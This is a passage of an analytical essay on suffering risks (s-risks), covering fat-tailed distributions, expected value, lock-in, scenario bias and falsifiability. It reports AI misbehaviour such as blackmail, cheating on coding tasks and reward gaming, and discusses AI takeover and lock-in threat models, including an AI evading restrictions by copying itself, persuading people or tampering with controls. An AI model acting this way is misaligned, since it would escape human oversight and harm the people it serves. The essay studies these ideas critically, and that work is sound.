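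The war data show that a record of past events can understate the average outcome. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed 565 conflicts since the year 1 that had each killed more than 3,000 people. The tail was so heavy that the average death toll appeared to be infinite, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than exist. When they built this limit into the calculation, the average was finite, but roughly two to three times the average of the recorded wars. Proponents can fairly conclude that the worst suffering so far is a poor guide to the average of what could happen. However, the Second World War, with about 73 million dead, was within a factor of a hundred of the limit. For s-risks, the worst known case may be twenty or more orders of magnitude below a physical limit, and there are no data on cases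 in between.

Baumann doubts that the range of possible outcomes makes future suffering more skewed than war. Most futures contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, so the worst could be worse by many orders of magnitude, but war casualties also span many orders of magnitude. Threats between powerful agents are one proposed mechanism for extreme outcomes, but he considers it very unlikely that anyone will carry them out on a large scale. No single source clearly dominates present-day suffering. Factory farming may be the largest source, but industrial fishing and insect farming could rival it.

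He concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should devote a significant fraction of their resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. This conclusion applies to a particular distribution. He groups futures by the state of the world at some later point, such as how far the powerful cooperate and what they value, and assigns each state the suffering one would expect from it today. This averages out unknowns that nobody can change, such as the size of the universe. He accepts that extremes are more likely to dominate if one ranks futures by the suffering that actually occurs.

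Even for the narrower distribution, the moderate conclusion holds only if σ is fairly small. Baumann doubts that expected suffering across these states spans more than about six orders of magnitude. If six orders of magnitude is the 90% range, σ is 4.2 and the worst 1% of states account for 97% of the total. If it is nearly the whole range, or six standard deviations, σ is 2.3 and the worst 1% account for about half. He leaves the value of σ open, so the model he recommends allows both a moderate and an extreme answer.

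Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* that even if the tail is very heavy, one or a few sources of suffering would not necessarily dominate. The richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, but they numbered more than three million and got rich in many different industries. Word frequencies are even more skewed. In a standard collection of American English, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, make up half the text, but someone trying to prevent 135 sources of suffering would not have a narrow focus.

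Vinding adds that broad measures, such as persuading more people to care about suffering, may reduce suffering slightly in many scenarios and so achieve more than measures aimed at the worst few. They are also safer when nobody knows which scenarios are the worst. This point, like Baumann's observation that the worst outcomes may be the hardest to prevent, concerns what to do about s-risks. It does not lower the expected total, so it does not address the objection that the total is meaningless.

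### An expected value that may not exist

War deaths have a finite average because the world's population is finite. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the future as a whole may have no expected value, even if every possible future has a finite value.

In decision theory, the Pasadena game is a gamble of this kind. Its possible payoffs alternate between gains and losses, and they grow larger as they become less likely. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The total depends on the order in which the terms are added, and a suitable order can produce any total. Since nothing about the gamble makes one order correct, it has no expected value.

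Wilkinson gets a similar result from a model of space settlement. Civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each cluster may found a new one or die out, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The average life may turn out good or miserable. The probability of a total value of size v, good or bad, then falls roughly in proportion to 1/v^1.5 as v grows. Multiplying by v to get the contribution to the expected value leaves 1/√v, which falls so slowly that its sum grows without limit. The good futures contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined. It remains undefined if misery is made more or less likely than happiness.

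Someone who counts only suffering has no good half to subtract, so the expected suffering in this model is infinite. That is no more useful, because it would still be infinite if a measure halved the probability of every bad future. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be physically impossible but points out that any credence in it above zero causes the problem. Under plain expected value theory, one could not even say that two breakfasts with identical effects on the future were equally good. Wilkinson therefore proposes an extension of the theory that can compare such prospects. Until people agree on some extension, a proponent who relies on expected suffering has to assume an upper limit on the suffering, and the result will depend partly on where that limit is.

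### How long the suffering would last

Estimates of the future's size often include a very large number of centuries, and Thorstad objects to this factor in particular. His paper, which also appeared in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), identifies three ways authors inflate the value of preventing human extinction.

Some authors confuse cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a long span, with the risk in each period. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could hold 10^16 future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because Bostrom's scenario lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. To reduce cumulative risk by that amount, humanity must have at least a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving the whole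 period, which requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad contrasts this with estimates of 15 to 20% for the present century, and doubts that anyone alive today can change the risks of the distant future by so much.

The same authors often leave out background risk, meaning all the other dangers that would remain after people had averted one of them. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model of its effect, which he credits to Toby Ord. If civilisation has a constant probability r of ending in each century, the chance that it survives the first century is 1 − r, the chance that it survives two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is the sum

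(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected length of the future is 0.8/0.2, or four centuries. At 0.1%, it is 999 centuries. As *High risk, low reward* points out, people who think that humanity is in great danger should therefore expect a short future. The next table shows how the estimates by Greaves and MacAskill change when Thorstad adds a constant risk.

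| Where people live | Original estimate of future lives | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 | 10^13 |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 | 10^22 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^28 |

The last row is still generous, because it assumes the galaxy is full from the start. Even light takes about a thousand centuries to cross the Milky Way, and at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of lasting that long is about one in 10^97.

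Thorstad's remaining criticism is that these estimates use the number of people a place could support as the number likely to live there. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and technology has not reversed the decline. Projections by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears suggest that if such trends continue, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. A smaller future population would also limit the suffering in some s-risk pathways. If 25 billion future people lived for 80 years each and ate farmed land animals at the 2020 average of about nine a year, farms would kill 18 trillion more animals. That is nine times the total since 1970, which is terrible but hardly astronomical. Thorstad acknowledges that the criticism is much weaker for digital minds, whose numbers do not depend on human birth rates. A digital population programmed to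 expand could come much closer to the physical maximum.

Most of the reasoning about duration carries over to s-risks if r is the chance per century that a suffering state ends. A collapse of civilisation would end most such states, and a revolt or a change in moral attitudes might too. If each century carried a 20% chance of collapse and an independent 20% chance of reform, the chance of the state ending in that century would be 36%, and its expected duration would be only 1.8 further centuries. Growth in the number of victims would increase the expected total, but not without limit. With a 20% chance of ending each century, the expected total would be 20 times the amount in the first century if suffering grew in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 180 times if it grew with the square of that number.

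This objection lowers an estimate far more when the estimate is large because the suffering lasts a long time than when it is large because many minds suffer at once. If 10^13 beings suffer in every century for a billion years, there are 10^20 suffering lives, and a 20% risk per century cuts that to 4 × 10^13. If 10^19 digital minds suffer in every century for a thousand years, the total is also 10^20, but the same risk cuts it only to about 3.6 × 10^19.

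### Whether a suffering state could be stable

Proponents can reply that the chance of ending need not be constant. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers the objection that history has always been in flux and always will be. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Rulers have lost control because they died, could not fix the values of their successors and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Rebels, foreign rivals and new inventions also upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove many of these obstacles.

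Suppose that one power dominates the world after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of what human minds can do. It could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, put the AGI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. It could also periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from the goal. A ruler might live indefinitely as a digital copy, and might design subjects who sincerely approved of the regime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar way to keep an AI workforce loyal, by continually replacing it with fresh copies of a loyal model.

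These mechanisms can greatly increase a regime's expected duration. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the idea that a short period of entrenchment can give rulers the means to entrench themselves for longer. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of falling in its first century, and that this chance halves in each later century. The probability that it never falls is then about 65%, and its expected duration is limited only by physical constraints. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the regime would last four full centuries on average.

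Proponents also don't need to be confident that this will happen. If someone has a credence of 0.9 that the risk is 20% per century and 0.1 that it is one in 100,000, the expected duration is about 10,000 centuries, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. The forum post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this kind of reply about the survival of humanity. As in the lognormal calculation, uncertainty about the risk raises the average.

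*High risk, low reward* considers a related idea, the "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then drops. If a suffering state faced a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, it would last about 640 centuries in expectation. If the dangerous period lasted fifty centuries, the expected duration would fall back to about four centuries, because the state would almost certainly end before reaching safety. Thorstad examines whether growing wisdom or wealth would make humanity safe and finds the arguments weak. But in a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single ruler. That outcome is close to the lock-in scenario that worries proponents most.

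The case for lock-in is speculative. It assumes that rulers can give an AI system a precise goal and keep that goal in place, and that nobody else can stop them. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points in its author's own case for the importance of this century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also not confident that the relevant events will occur, and expects developments this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good or bad the future will be. The same technology could also make a humane constitution permanent, which would prevent s-risks.

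A proponent who uses lock-in to defend a huge size must also check that the probability fits that size. Thorstad criticises a model of biological risks for estimating the level of risk and the number of future lives separately, although a riskier future contains fewer lives. The five-premise example could go wrong in the same way. Its fourth premise, that nobody stops the suffering for a long time, has a credence of 0.2. If the 10^20 lives require a billion years, 0.2 must be the credence that the suffering lasts a billion years. Someone who would give 0.2 to a few centuries should give much less to a billion years. But a critic who lowers the 0.2 for this reason cannot also apply the constant-risk formula to the 10^20, because that would count the same doubt twice.

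## Vivid scenarios and science-fiction imagery

The credences in the five-premise example were assumed. In practice, people have to rely on judgment to estimate the probability that computers will one day run minds that suffer, and critics suspect that stories distort that judgment. A scenario with a villain, a motive and a setting is easier to picture than a bare claim, and its details seem to support one another. It therefore feels more probable as its author adds details, although each addition can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. Readers who react this way begin the multiplication with a credence that is too high.

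### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, yet the average estimate for both was more than three times as high.

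Two other comparisons showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. The forecasters estimated a 0.22% chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but a 0.36% chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Among 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

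Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The result shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. Perhaps those who read only about the break didn't think of an invasion, and the longer question reminded the others of a real way for relations to collapse. Tversky and Kahneman favour a different explanation, that people naturally ask how likely a break would be if Russia invaded, and the higher answer to that question raises their estimate for the two events together. A reader of an s-risk scenario could make the same mistake by asking how likely a dictator with total surveillance would be to torment dissidents, and then assigning a similar probability to the whole scenario, including the dictator's rise to power.

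Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a short description of a secretive import-export dealer under police investigation and asked them to rank what the police might find. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, even though adding this motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in other problems when the motive was plausible but did not come to mind unprompted. Many incidental s-risks involve a motive of this kind, such as the wish to predict how people will behave.

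Psychologists have long argued about how general the effect is. Their usual test case is Linda, an invented woman whom Tversky and Kahneman described as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. Of 142 students who saw both options, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some critics blamed the wording, since people use "and" loosely. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on this dispute in a preregistered study with 1,032 online participants. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and feminists. The averages were about 10 and 19, and less ambiguous wording made no difference.

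The effect did not appear for a second character, James, the rebellious son of a musician and a painter. Participants guessed that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were both Republicans and artists. So the effect is real but depends on the description. The replication also used personality sketches, so it only indirectly supports the result about forecasts.

People make the mistake less often when they have a chance to notice it. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* found that small rewards significantly lowered the error rate on the Linda problem, and that letting participants consult one another lowered it sharply, especially in groups of three. But money did not help in a dice game run by Tversky and Kahneman, where 65% of students made the equivalent mistake when they could win $25 and 62% did when the bet was hypothetical.

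Rewording a question can make people less likely to rate a specific case as more common than the broader category that contains it. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's surveys, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Only 11% made this error when they estimated numbers out of 100 men and also had to say how many were over 55.

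The same wording suits the five-premise example. Out of 10,000 possible futures, digital minds can suffer in 5,000. People or AI systems make very many of them in 1,500 of those futures, many of the minds suffer severely in 450, nobody stops the suffering for a long time in 90, and it spreads beyond Earth in 9. This wording makes it hard to overlook how few futures fit the whole story.

### Imagining an outcome

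Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, perhaps even without detail. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the effect did not appear in predictions of the team's record. Also asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference. Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

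Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, and the football result was mixed. But Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) cite similar findings that people believe more strongly in an imagined future event when they can picture it easily and well. These findings concern events in people's own lives, and belief in such events also depends on how well they fit with what people know about themselves. The effect may be weaker for an s-risk centuries from now, which would not be part of anyone's own life.

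Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about twenty years scoring political experts' predictions, tested how imagining many possible outcomes affects experts' forecasts. Consultants sell such exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. As Econlib (2006) recounts from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% beforehand, as they should, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The exercise also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. Open-minded specialists were the most susceptible, although open-minded experts had forecast better in the rest of the study.

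LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. He says there is limited evidence that accuracy suffered. Still, the people most susceptible to the effect were open-minded specialists imagining change in detail, which is a fair description of researchers who work on s-risks.

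These distortions are small compared with the other uncertainties in the scale argument. In the forecasting comparisons, the longer description raised the estimate by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4, and a total of 158% means that the experts' probabilities were too high overall by a factor of about 1.6. If a vivid story had tripled each of the five credences in the example, correcting them would divide the product by 3^5, or 243. The probability would drop from 0.0009 to about 3.7 in a million, and the expected number of suffering lives to 3.7 × 10^14, which is still 3,700 times the number of humans ever born. The correction therefore matters much more for judging whether the scenario is at all likely than for an argument that multiplies its probability by 10^20.

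However, the experiments measure only how far people break the rules of probability. An estimate can be consistent with those rules and still be far too high, so the real distortion could be much larger.

### Fiction in the case for s-risks

Films and television pose another problem because their writers choose events to hold an audience. In 2007, Yudkowsky warned against generalising from fictional evidence. He complained that when he mentioned advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though these were past cases to learn from. A film is not evidence of what AI will do, yet it gives the discussion a starting point. Even people who reject its plot may debate how far the future will differ from it and never consider outcomes that would not interest a screenwriter.

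Daniel, a proponent, used fiction openly in his 2017 talk. He described a *Black Mirror* episode in which a man called Matt has to make Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, run her owner's household. When Greta refuses, Matt speeds up her time so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel presented this as fiction rather than a forecast, since no scenario that people imagine now is likely to come true in exactly that form. He later added that the episode does not depict an s-risk. He used it to illustrate the importance of artificial minds that can suffer, and to show that someone can cause severe suffering without wanting it for its own sake.

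One reader of the published version objected that generalising from fiction is not useful. This is unfair to Daniel's reasoning, since he does not treat the episode as evidence. But a scene may influence people despite a disclaimer. Carroll's students knew they were only imagining the election result, and imagining it still influenced their predictions. Daniel also returned to the scene to explain what an s-risk is, asking the audience to think of Greta's confinement multiplied by many orders of magnitude.

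Critics also compare other warnings about AI to science fiction. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at a cybersecurity firm and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. "I think they're sci-fi," he said of the arguments that AI could wipe out humanity, adding that they help AI companies to recruit. He did not mention s-risks, but if a resemblance to fiction counted against extinction scenarios, it would count at least as much against scenarios with digital minds in torment.

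The same article quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety concerns and found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. Anyone who warns of an unprecedented danger has this difficulty, because a general warning gives the audience little to examine, while a specific one sounds like a film and is almost certainly wrong in its details.

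### Whether strange futures get too little credence

The Center for Reducing Suffering concedes that some s-risk scenarios sound like science fiction, but argues that this does not make them far-fetched, because the future has always looked bizarre to people in the past. A scenario that resembles fiction can still be possible. Novelists, for example, wrote about journeys to the Moon long before anyone made one.

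But even if most great changes would have sounded bizarre beforehand, most bizarre predictions could still be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 great changes happen in a century, and that 18 of them would have sounded bizarre at its start. If people had made 1,800 bizarre predictions by then, including all 18 of these, then 90% of the great changes sounded bizarre, but only 1% of the bizarre predictions came true. An s-risk scenario is one of the predictions, so the relevant figure is the share of bizarre predictions that come true, and nobody knows what that share really is.

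Daniel answers the charge of absurdity by appealing to the availability heuristic. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened. He admits that he too first found such ideas absurd, given that humans cannot even send people to Mars.

This is the mechanism Carroll proposed, and it can work in either direction. Someone who has never thought about digital minds may give them too little weight, while someone who has just heard about Greta has a ready example and may give them too much. Daniel's reply therefore works best for people who have not heard the talk.

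According to LeCompte, the forecasters Tetlock studied tended to overestimate the probability of rare events and of change, and to underestimate that of the status quo, and experts did this more than well-informed amateurs. This is some evidence against a general habit of underestimating the unfamiliar. But Tetlock asked about outcomes he had already described, so the answers are a poor guide to how people treat possibilities that nobody has mentioned to them.

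Proponents can find better support in Tversky and Kahneman. They warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios rate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If s-risks can come about in many separate ways, someone who pictures a few of them could overestimate the probability of each and still underestimate the total.

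### Taking the story away

The psychology can raise or lower a credence, so a better check is to remove the story and see whether each feature that the conclusion needs still has some support. The table applies this check to the *Black Mirror* episode, and its last row adds a feature that an s-risk requires but the episode lacks.

| Feature | Support from outside the story |
|---|---|
| A digital mind can suffer | Most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle, according to Daniel, but there is no confirmed case |
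| Someone causes severe suffering without wanting it for its own sake | Factory farming and most wars |
| Months of confinement pass in seconds | A faster computer runs the same program faster, if such a program is possible |
| This happens to vast numbers of minds | Programs are easy to copy, but this does not show that anyone would make so many suffering ones |

Most of Daniel's case does not depend on the episode, which he uses only as an illustration. But some of his other examples are also imaginary. In one, the first artificial minds that can suffer cannot communicate, so their makers hurt them without noticing. In another, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips runs sentient simulations to improve its methods. Daniel says that nobody thinks the paperclip scenario very likely, and offers it as one case in a broad class in which a powerful system pursues a goal that is neither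 humane nor cruel. His argument requires a probability for the whole class, which cannot be derived from this example.

The test also reveals a gap in reasoning that the examples can hide. Daniel concludes that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about extinction already consider. This does not follow, because an AI system could wipe out humanity without creating any minds that suffer. An AI system seizing control and creating vast numbers of suffering minds is less probable than an AI system seizing control, and Daniel gives no credences that would show how much less.

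Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. If someone insists that severe suffering always requires a sadist, one coherent counterexample, even a fictional one, is enough to make them reconsider, but it isn't evidence of how often severe suffering would occur without one.

Readers can run a similar check on themselves by writing down their credence in a scenario before and after reading it. If it has risen, they should be able to name the fact or overlooked pathway that raised it. They should also write down credences for the competing futures, including dull ones in which computers never feel anything, and check whether the total exceeds 100%. Scaling the total back to 100% removes the contradiction but preserves any change the stories made to the proportions between outcomes, so the estimates from before the story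 are worth keeping. When Tetlock confronted experts with their inflated totals, LeCompte reports, the open-minded ones tended to shift towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise, while the more dogmatic ones tended to return to their original estimates.

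## Whether the claims can be tested

Critics often call warnings of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation would contradict them. If this is true of s-risks, no observation will correct a credence that started too high because of a vivid story or a bad guess. But people use "unfalsifiable" for three different complaints, and each needs a different answer.

Critics who call these claims untestable sometimes mean only that the events are too far in the future. If digital minds suffer on other planets in the year 5000, nobody alive today will find out. Distance in time alone is a weak objection. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years, and scientists trust this forecast because the same theory correctly describes older stars that astronomers can observe now.

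A theory is open to a more serious complaint if it predicts nothing that should happen before the disaster. An astronomer who expected an asteroid to hit Earth in thirty years could say where to look for it next month. If a theory predicts only the disaster itself, nobody can catch a mistake in time.

Critics may also mean that believers reinterpret the theory to fit whatever happens. If believers take an AI system's good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding its intentions, and bad behaviour as a sign of danger, then its behaviour is not evidence for or against the theory. This is a fault of the believers rather than the theory, and they can guard against it by writing down in advance what would change their minds.

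### The charge against extinction arguments

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025), written by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, is the fullest recent statement of these complaints. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with goals alien to human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect. The essay is therefore about extinction and does not discuss s-risks.

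Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that is supported by evidence and has testable implications for AI systems that come before superintelligence. They call a theory without such implications "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. In the book's main chapter on why AI goals would go wrong, they found a fictional dialogue of about 800 words, more than 1,400 words about an invented company, and almost no research.

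The book's online appendix lists six kinds of real misbehaviour, including blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these fit their theory of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human. Since both sides can claim the same cases, neither "alien drives" nor "human drives" seems precise enough to rule much out.

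Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of reinterpreting their theory. In their view, the two did not expect systems this capable to be so easy to make friendly, but later maintained that the theory had always allowed for it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is imperfect, because people know much more about why colleagues bring cookies than about how training shapes an AI system's goals.

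Finally, the essay compares the book's method to theology. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares develop untestable theories about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist, support them with long abstract arguments and allegories, and allow only two endings, success or total extinction. Barnett and colleagues would not call the false belief in a flat Earth theological, because it at least starts from observation. Engineers also reason abstractly about machines that nobody has built, but they start from tested theories, so the comparison adds little to the complaint about missing evidence.

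Some of these points do not apply to the case for s-risks, which does not assume that the future has only two possible endings. Ultrapowerful AI systems matter to some s-risk pathways, but not to factory farming on other planets. Barnett and colleagues also object to extreme confidence, but many proponents call s-risks unlikely. That makes the proponents' claims harder to test, because a century of good news would not contradict a credence of 1%.

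The complaint about missing predictions fully applies, because proponents have published few forecasts that anyone could check within a decade. Baumann admits that there are no clear feedback loops. Reinterpretation is also a danger, because someone who learns that digital minds cannot suffer can always turn to a different pathway to astronomical suffering. That is legitimate only if their total credence in astronomical suffering falls, as it did in the earlier illustration with digital minds and space settlement.

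Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible AI risks are those with precedents in existing AI systems. For s-risks, human indifference has precedents, but no software has been confirmed to suffer. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists three questions that the extinction argument leaves open: how hard it is to align AI with human goals, whether misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Answers would bear on s-risk scenarios in which AI seizes control, but would not show whether software can suffer.

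### Replies to the charge

A forum post written in response to the essay, *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, accepts that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little evidence, but adds that this does not make them wrong. Its author puts the risk at about 10% and thinks people's estimates depend largely on their priors, the credences they start with.

Another critic of the essay, writing as S.K., argues that good behaviour so far is weak evidence. No known model could live independently of humans or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. This argument can be tested, since behaviour should get worse as models become able to gain from behaving badly. S.K. is less convincing on the essay's claim that developers can find and fix problems one version at a time, because the reply relies on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which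 a company notices the problem very late.

Defenders of the extinction argument also say that falsifiability is symmetric. If optimists and pessimists expect the same observations until the very end, nobody can test one view against the other, so optimists cannot object that pessimism is untestable. Critics reply that the forecast "an s-risk will occur some day" differs from its denial. An s-risk would confirm the forecast and refute the denial, but no finite wait without one could refute the forecast or prove the denial, so only the denial is falsifiable on the usual definition.

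Critics are right that the prediction of astronomical suffering doesn't meet the definition of a falsifiable claim, but this gives them little advantage. Only the catastrophe itself could refute their denial, and by then the refutation would be useless. Most proponents claim neither that the catastrophe will happen nor that it won't. They give it a probability, which no single outcome can contradict. An earlier observation would help test the claims if the two sides considered it unequally likely.

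Bets are one way to find such observations. Two readers discussed one in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues. A pessimist cannot collect winnings after extinction, so one reader suggested that the pessimist receive $1,000 in 2026 and return $2,000 plus interest in 2035. Even this would not work for an s-risk centuries away, and people could bet only on early signs.

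### Evidence that falls short of refutation

Evidence can also shift a credence without contradicting any claim. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds in favour of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and is irrelevant if the ratio is 1.

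Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, apply this to the question of whether AI systems are conscious. Their model links 206 observable features to 13 views about what indicates consciousness, and experts judged how likely the large language models of 2024 were to have each feature. The starting probability was 1/6, which is odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. The likelihood ratio came out at 0.43, so the new odds are

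0.2 × 0.43 = 0.086,

and the new probability is 0.086/1.086, or about 8%. The evidence roughly halved the probability but refuted nothing. The ratio was 4.6 for chickens, 28 for humans and 0.05 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

Shiller and colleagues warn against adopting the 8% figure, because they chose the starting point partly for illustration. With the same ratio, someone who started at 50% would end at 30%, and someone who started at 1% would end at 0.4%. The ratio is more informative than the 8% figure, but it depends on how strongly they assumed each feature supports consciousness. They also treated related features as independent, which could count the same evidence twice.

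A prediction supports a theory only if rival theories made the result less likely. Another reader of the Mechanize essay made this point about the claim that Yudkowsky had foreseen the kinds of misbehaviour that AI systems now show. In 1998, before Yudkowsky wrote about friendly AI, researchers reported that a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle went round in circles because they had rewarded it for moving towards its goal without penalising it for moving away. Anyone who knew that literature would have expected similar misbehaviour, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. In a discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a defender of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold short-term predictions that came true.

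Bayes' rule also requires proponents to lower their credence in an s-risk if evidence that would have raised it does not appear. Suppose that a proponent with a credence of 0.3 would raise it to 0.5 after a certain result, and thinks that the result has a one-in-four chance of appearing. If the result does not appear, the credence must drop to about 0.23. A proponent who cites factory farming as evidence of indifference must therefore lower their credence in an s-risk if countries abolish factory farming.

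### Models that leave out what matters

Bayes' rule still needs evidence, which may be hard to get for some risks. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model must contain to help evaluate the argument for it. In their analogy, someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot test that argument, however accurate the rest of the model is.

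They arrive at five conditions:

- The modellers must have tried to represent reality at least roughly.
- "Humans" and "harm" cannot be basic elements of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument. A game with one action called "help" and another called "harm" assumes that difficulty away.
- The AI system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
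- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- The AI system must have a possible way round its restrictions, such as persuading people to act for it, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or exploiting something its designers did not know.

Each condition makes the model more complicated, but a rigorous proof needs a model simple enough for experts to work out the best strategy. Experts can do this for some kinds of poker, which have no outcome that represents extinction, but not for the real world, which meets the other conditions. Experiments are the alternative, but informative ones may require AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to assess the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not the risk is real.

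They have not proved that an adequate simple model is impossible, and anyone trying to prove that AI is safe would face the same difficulty. The result weakens the case for high confidence on both sides. By similar reasoning, s-risks would be at least as hard to model. Someone modeling the five-premise example could not simply label some programs as suffering, because critics dispute whether programs can suffer at all. Testing whether they can might also require causing the suffering that the test is meant to detect.

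### What the next decade could show

Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the problem into parts that researchers can study separately. The five-premise example is already split this way, and some of its premises are much easier to test than others. The table lists observations that should change the credence in each premise, still assuming that the earlier premises hold.

| Premise and credence | Should raise it | Should lower it |
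|---|---|---|
| Digital minds can suffer (0.5) | Signs of distress that survive replication and have no simpler explanation; agreement on a theory of consciousness that software can satisfy | Strong evidence that consciousness requires living tissue |
| People or AI systems make very many of them (0.3) | Emulations of ever larger brains; mass production of systems with features that leading theories link to consciousness | Wide use of designs meant to exclude consciousness |
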